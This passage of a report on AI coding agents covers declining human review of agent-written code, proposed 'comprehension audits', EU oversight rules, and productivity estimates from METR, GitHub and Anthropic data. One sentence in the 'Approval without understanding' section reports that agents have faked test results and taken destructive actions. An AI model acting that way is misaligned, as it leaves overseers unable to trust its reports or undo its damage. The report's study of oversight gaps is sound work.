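Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared pull requests from early 2024 with those from late 2025 to mid-2026 in projects belonging to 224 organizations. The median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code in the later period. Among changes that a person reviewed, human comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half. They fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with traces of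 AI use and to 46% for those without, though some of the second group must also have involved AI. Reviewers may have commented less because the code was cleaner or because automatic reviewers now make the minor points, so the drop only suggests that they paid less attention.

The share of changes with any human review held up better, at about 80% where there was no trace of AI. It was much lower for 42 accounts that used automation to submit many changes, at least 300 merged in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but fewer than 30% later, or about 40% when Bodkin and colleagues compared only projects active throughout. Some of this lower review rate may be sensible, since such accounts can submit many routine updates. Bodkin and colleagues also selected the accounts for volume, whether or not they used AI.

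### Approval without understanding

Reviewing a change normally catches mistakes and ensures that somebody other than the author knows what the change does. When an agent writes the change and its user approves it unread, possibly nobody knows. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that people there were losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of research done by models, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

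For most software, the consequence is slower repair. If an invoice program starts charging some customers twice and nobody knows how it works, the company has to learn that before fixing it, probably by asking another agent. The risk is greater when agents do AI research, because a flaw in the code that trains a model can end up in the model itself, where it may be hard to detect and can be removed only by costly retraining. Agents have also faked test results and taken destructive actions, which a supervisor who reads only their summaries is less likely to notice.

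*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Extra sessions can widen this gap by producing more experiments and code that need checking, and by leaving researchers with less hands-on knowledge to check them with. But automation can also narrow it. Agents leave detailed records, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and software can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. Researchers who no longer write routine code could spend that time on oversight, but they could also spend it starting more agents.

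Weak supervision also makes it harder to say who is responsible. A person who has to approve forty results in a day may have no realistic chance of finding an error, even though she is the obvious person to blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which a person takes the blame for a system they could not understand or control. A company that sets targets for output but none for review puts its staff in that position. He et al. recommend also setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

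Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly through "comprehension audits." Independent experts would pick a piece of work at an AI company and spend up to about ninety minutes questioning the people responsible for it, as in a thesis defense. Those people could not use AI to produce their answers. For each important aspect of the design, at least one of them would have to explain what it does and why. If they failed, the company could not release anything that depended on the work until they had closed the gap in their understanding.

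A few audits would be enough to expose a widespread problem. If people don't understand a quarter of their projects, auditing 17 chosen at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one of these. If they don't understand 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Nobody has yet tried the method at a leading AI company. It might improve supervision even of work that is never audited. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, cited in the proposal, people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and relied less on automation.

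Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand what they can and can't do, interpret their output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The Act doesn't class ordinary programming with agents as high-risk, although a developer might use agents to build a high-risk system.

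The requirement does not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee, and Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't specify how much the overseer has to understand. It does name automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and provides that overseers should be able to stay aware of this tendency in themselves. In the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, instructions and training weren't enough to prevent that bias. A company that wants its overseers to catch mistakes will probably also have to give each of them less to oversee.

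## Whether more finished work means more value

Work can pass every check and still be worth little. Skeptics of parallel agents argue that people hand over the tasks that are easiest to delegate, such as small fixes and charts for internal use, and that these are often the least valuable. The rest of the job, such as deciding what to build and persuading customers to use it, takes as long as before.

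### When only part of a job gets faster

Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that Osmani applies to human judgment, shows how much the slow part matters. If a share f of a job becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / [(1 − f) + f/k]

times as fast. Suppose a developer spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other 20 on design, planning and customers. If agents make the coding eight times as fast, it takes 2.5 hours, and she finishes the week's work in 22.5 hours, or 1.78 times as fast. If they made it eighty times as fast, the gain would rise only to 1.98, and it can never exceed 2.

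The law assumes that a person always needs the same mix of tasks, but people change what they do when some tasks take less time. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes three kinds of uplift, the factor by which AI raises what a person produces. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster they can do the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster they can do the work they do now. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth, and it should fall between the other two.

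Suppose AI cuts a worker's coding from four hours of her eight-hour day to two. Her old tasks then take six hours, an uplift of 1.33. She spends the remaining two hours on a dashboard that would have taken her 20 hours by hand. Without AI, her new day's work would take 28 hours, so the uplift on new tasks is 3.5. She didn't build the dashboard before she had AI, so it is presumably worth less than 20 hours of her old work. But she chose it over her usual tasks, and in those two hours she could have done 2.7 hours' worth of her old work, so it is presumably worth at least that much. The value of her day has therefore grown by a factor of between 1.33 and 3.5.

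*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for cases in which uplift on new tasks is far greater than uplift in value. Such tasks may be common. In METR's transcript study, about half of the sampled pull requests were work that people would not have done without AI. Counting new tasks as a gain in value also assumes that people choose them sensibly. If someone builds a dashboard because it is fun, it could be worthless, and her day would then be worth no more than before. METR's 2026 survey therefore asks about speed and value separately, and defines value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable."

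### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in its first four years. The company warns that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain," because it measures quantity rather than quality. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR used an economic model to estimate how much more research the extra code represents. He presents the conclusion as his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

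The model uses a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. In the common Cobb-Douglas form, research output is

C^β × N^(1 − β),

where C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else researchers produce, and β is the share of their time that went to coding before AI. If that share was half and N hasn't changed, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as much research.

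This figure is higher than the 1.78 that Amdahl's law gives for the same speed-up, because a Cobb-Douglas function allows extra code to make up for some of the other work. For example, a researcher who can get code quickly might test ten versions of an idea instead of working out beforehand which is best.

Economists call the ease of such replacement the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero for left and right shoes, since an extra left shoe is useless by itself, and very high for butter and margarine. Cobb-Douglas assumes an elasticity of 1. For other values, Kwa uses a more general function in which

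U = [βg^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ − 1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1).

Here U is the uplift, g is how many times faster AI makes coding, and M is the growth in code. Since M is 8, each elasticity implies one value of g and one value of U.

| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up in coding | Implied share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
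| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers shift their time away from coding. They could then produce eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster, which would leave them a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up would explain the increase.

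The effects cancel almost exactly at 8 because 8 is close to e², or about 7.4. The range would also stay fairly narrow for other numbers. For example, if code had grown fourfold, elasticities from 0.5 to 2 would give an uplift between 1.87 and 2.14.

If the elasticity were zero, as in Amdahl's law, the amount of code could not increase eightfold. Researchers would write only as much code as the rest of their work could use, and with half their time spent on that other work, code could at most double. So either extra code can replace some other work, or much of the new code is less useful than the old code.

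The estimate depends much more on how much of researchers' time went to coding. Kwa uses 50% because it is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 2 if coding took a third of their time and 1.68 if it took a quarter.

It also falls if the new code isn't equivalent to the old. In METR's early-2025 randomized trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (plausible range 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. Kwa combines this adjustment with the assumption that AI speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code, and gets an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

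Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the growth. Output per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code. It has more than tripled since, but the newer models don't seem to write much longer code than earlier ones.

Barely useful code is harder to rule out. At METR, Kwa has seen people build a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Nate Rush, another METR researcher, suggests that the new code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of it might be nearly worthless. If so, real output grew only about 2.5 times, which implies an uplift of about 1.6.

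Kwa's best guess is 2.5. In March, the median estimate among 130 people on Anthropic's research teams was that AI let them produce four times as much on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. All these estimates are well above one and well below eight.

A faster researcher doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt by which an uplift of 2.83 would make research about 1.77 times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a second copy of a finding is worth almost nothing, whereas a second copy of a product is worth as much as the first. More research agents therefore help only if the work divides into different useful tasks.

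### Trials that timed one task at a time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial designed to measure speed. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

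The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools dated from February to June 2025 and the developers worked on one task at a time. The gap between the developers' perceived and actual speed still matters, because many later estimates, including the one from Anthropic's research teams, depend on people judging their own gains.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so AI could have slowed either group.

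METR considers even these figures unreliable, because people avoided the half of the experiment in which they had to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

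If developers keep even a few tasks out of a trial, the results can miss the entire gain from AI. Suppose a developer has five tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts one of them to an hour and doesn't help with the others, so the total falls from 50 hours to 41, or by 18%. If she keeps out the one task that AI does well, the trial will show no gain. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. But some participants said they chose different kinds of tasks now that they had agents, so even a correct measure of speed might not equal the gain in value.

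Timing tasks individually can also hide the time saved by running several agents at once. Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take two hours by hand and two and a half hours with an agent. If she runs the agents together, she finishes both tasks in two and a half hours instead of four, but a trial that timed each task from start to finish would report a 25% slowdown. Counting only the minutes she was busy would solve this in principle, but some developers told METR that they found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they had worked on something else in the meantime.

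### From code to released software

Measuring how much people finish over several weeks avoids the timing problem because it includes work from parallel sessions. The answer then depends on what counts as finished.

*Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026) used a program to identify AI-written Python code in the work of about 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' output of code contributions by only 3.6%. The paper went online in January 2026, so its data can't cover the agents that came out later that year.

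In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, interactive agents edit code while the developer supervises, and autonomous agents complete whole tasks unattended. They compared each adopter with a similar developer a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

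| What they counted | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Commits, the study's main measure of coding activity, rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% when interactive agents were added, and 180% when autonomous agents were added too. Releases, in which developers package a version for others to use, rose by only 30%. More verbose code could explain some of the growth in lines of code, but it could hardly explain the gap between commits and releases.

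People may adopt a tool just when they are about to work harder, so the study repeated its analysis on tools without AI. A paid GitHub plan had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose 23% after people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Timing may therefore explain some of the gain from AI, but not most of it.

The 180% is an average of individual percentages, and the least active developers gained the most. If one person goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. Total output therefore probably grew less than the averages suggest.

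Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with more human work. Fitted to the results for autocomplete, the model gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code does little to replace the work of reviewing and releasing it. At that value, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59% without more human work at that stage. Interactive agents did much better than this because they also help with later stages. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving closer to the finished product as tools improve.

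An elasticity of 0.25 is hard to reconcile with Kwa's reading of the Anthropic figures. Under his formula, researchers would now be writing code about 270 times as fast as before and spending 1.5% of their time on it. The two elasticities describe different things, since Kwa's concerns code and all other research work, while Demirer and colleagues' concerns each stage of producing software. AI research may also make better use of extra code than ordinary software does. But if researchers at Anthropic resemble the developers on GitHub, much of the eightfold increase must be code that adds little.

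The figure for releases is limited as evidence about parallel agents. The study couldn't separate autonomous agents' contribution to releases, so the 30% comes entirely from the other two kinds of tool. There is little sign that the agents had a large effect, since releases by people who adopted OpenAI's Codex rose by just 0.2%, give or take about eight percentage points. But the developers in the study had all adopted their tools by the end of 2025, and later models may have changed the results. The effect of Claude Code on commits had already risen sharply when Opus 4.5 came out that November.

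The paper also examines whether people use the extra software. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000, and new Android apps recovered somewhat after years of decline. Yet total use of each month's new releases during their first three months stayed flat or fell, as measured by downloads for Android and Chrome and by the number of ratings for the iPhone.

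The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that the additional apps aren't serving niche audiences either, which may go too far. If the number of new apps doubled over the same period, the number with at least ten ratings would still have grown by a third, so some of the additional apps may have found users. But because total use was flat, they probably drew those users largely from other new apps.

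### Thirty thousand changes a day

Anthropic's code has grown much faster than the software in app stores. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The higher figure seems to describe the busiest day. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes a company chart with about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9. Growth from May to a typical day in early September was therefore closer to sevenfold than twelvefold.

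At that volume, the company says, infrastructure rather than writing code now limits how fast it can build things. That infrastructure was designed for the amount of code that people write. It includes source control, which stores the code and the history of every change, and the systems that build and test each new version. Anthropic's automatic tests fetched a copy of the code about 25 million times a day. With Git, the standard source-control system, the simplest way of fetching it would have moved more than 600 petabytes (600 million gigabytes) of data a day.

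A team of seven built a replacement called Scion, and the company completed the move from Git in five months. Amdahl's law treats the slow part of a job as fixed, but here a small team sped it up considerably. Some slow parts will be harder to speed up. Anthropic had already found that human code review was becoming a bottleneck, and that its staff were producing far more ideas and tools than it could pursue. More computers and better software can store any number of changes, but they aren't enough to determine which ideas are worth a team's time.

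Like OpenAI's agent-workdays, merged changes measure activity, so a corrected typo can count as much as a major feature. Each change may also represent less work than before, because Anthropic replaced ordinary pull requests with the "change requests" of a new review system between late May and mid-July. If people split the same work into more change requests than they did pull requests, the count rises without any extra work. The switch can't easily explain the later rise from between 6,000 and 8,000 changes on a weekday in mid-July to about 17,000.

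Anthropic calls the demand for merging code "practically infinite." If so, much of that demand must be for changes people want only because they are so easy to make.

### Whether cheap work is still worth doing

Work that takes little human effort can be valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Presumably nobody would have spent that long on the fixes, so they were worth less than four years of work, but they may well have been worth many times the engineer's actual effort. The thirty small chores that Duthu cleared in three weeks are a more modest example.

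A task delegated to an agent still takes time that the person could spend on something else, so it isn't worth delegating just because the agent makes it quicker. Suppose a job would take someone four hours by hand and isn't worth four hours of her time. An agent cuts it to two hours, but if agents also halve the time her main work takes, she could do four hours' worth of main work in those two hours, so the job still isn't worth doing. It becomes worthwhile only if agents speed it up more than they speed up her main work, or if she runs out of main work that agents can help with. Both happen, but often neither is true when someone fills every free session with whatever is easiest to delegate.

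Another reply is that the benefits take time to appear. New software has to find users, and its developers have to learn what those users want. Demirer and colleagues found that releases rose gradually after people adopted interactive agents, as one would expect if projects take months to complete. They measured releases up to 30 weeks after adoption, so they may have missed some of the eventual gain. For downloads, no study has yet followed the same apps long enough to see whether use catches up. The existing data cover barely a year of agents and only the first three months of each app's life.

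Counts of releases and downloads may also miss much of the value. A release with thirty improvements counts the same as one with three. The app-store figures cover only new apps, not improvements to existing ones, and neither measure covers software that a company builds for itself. Anthropic's 800 fixes would not appear in any app store. Even with a company's internal data, He and colleagues could count how many changes it merged and later undid, but not what the changes were worth to it.

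The evidence best supports the reply that some new tasks become worth doing once they take little effort. It includes concrete examples, and the 30% rise in releases suggests that at least some of the additional code reaches a finished product. Delay and unmeasured internal value could explain some of the gap between activity and use, but so could a large volume of work that nobody needs much, and we can't tell these explanations apart from the available data. For now, a person's gain from running more agents is probably well below what a count of her finished tasks suggests, especially if she would never have done most of the additional tasks by hand.
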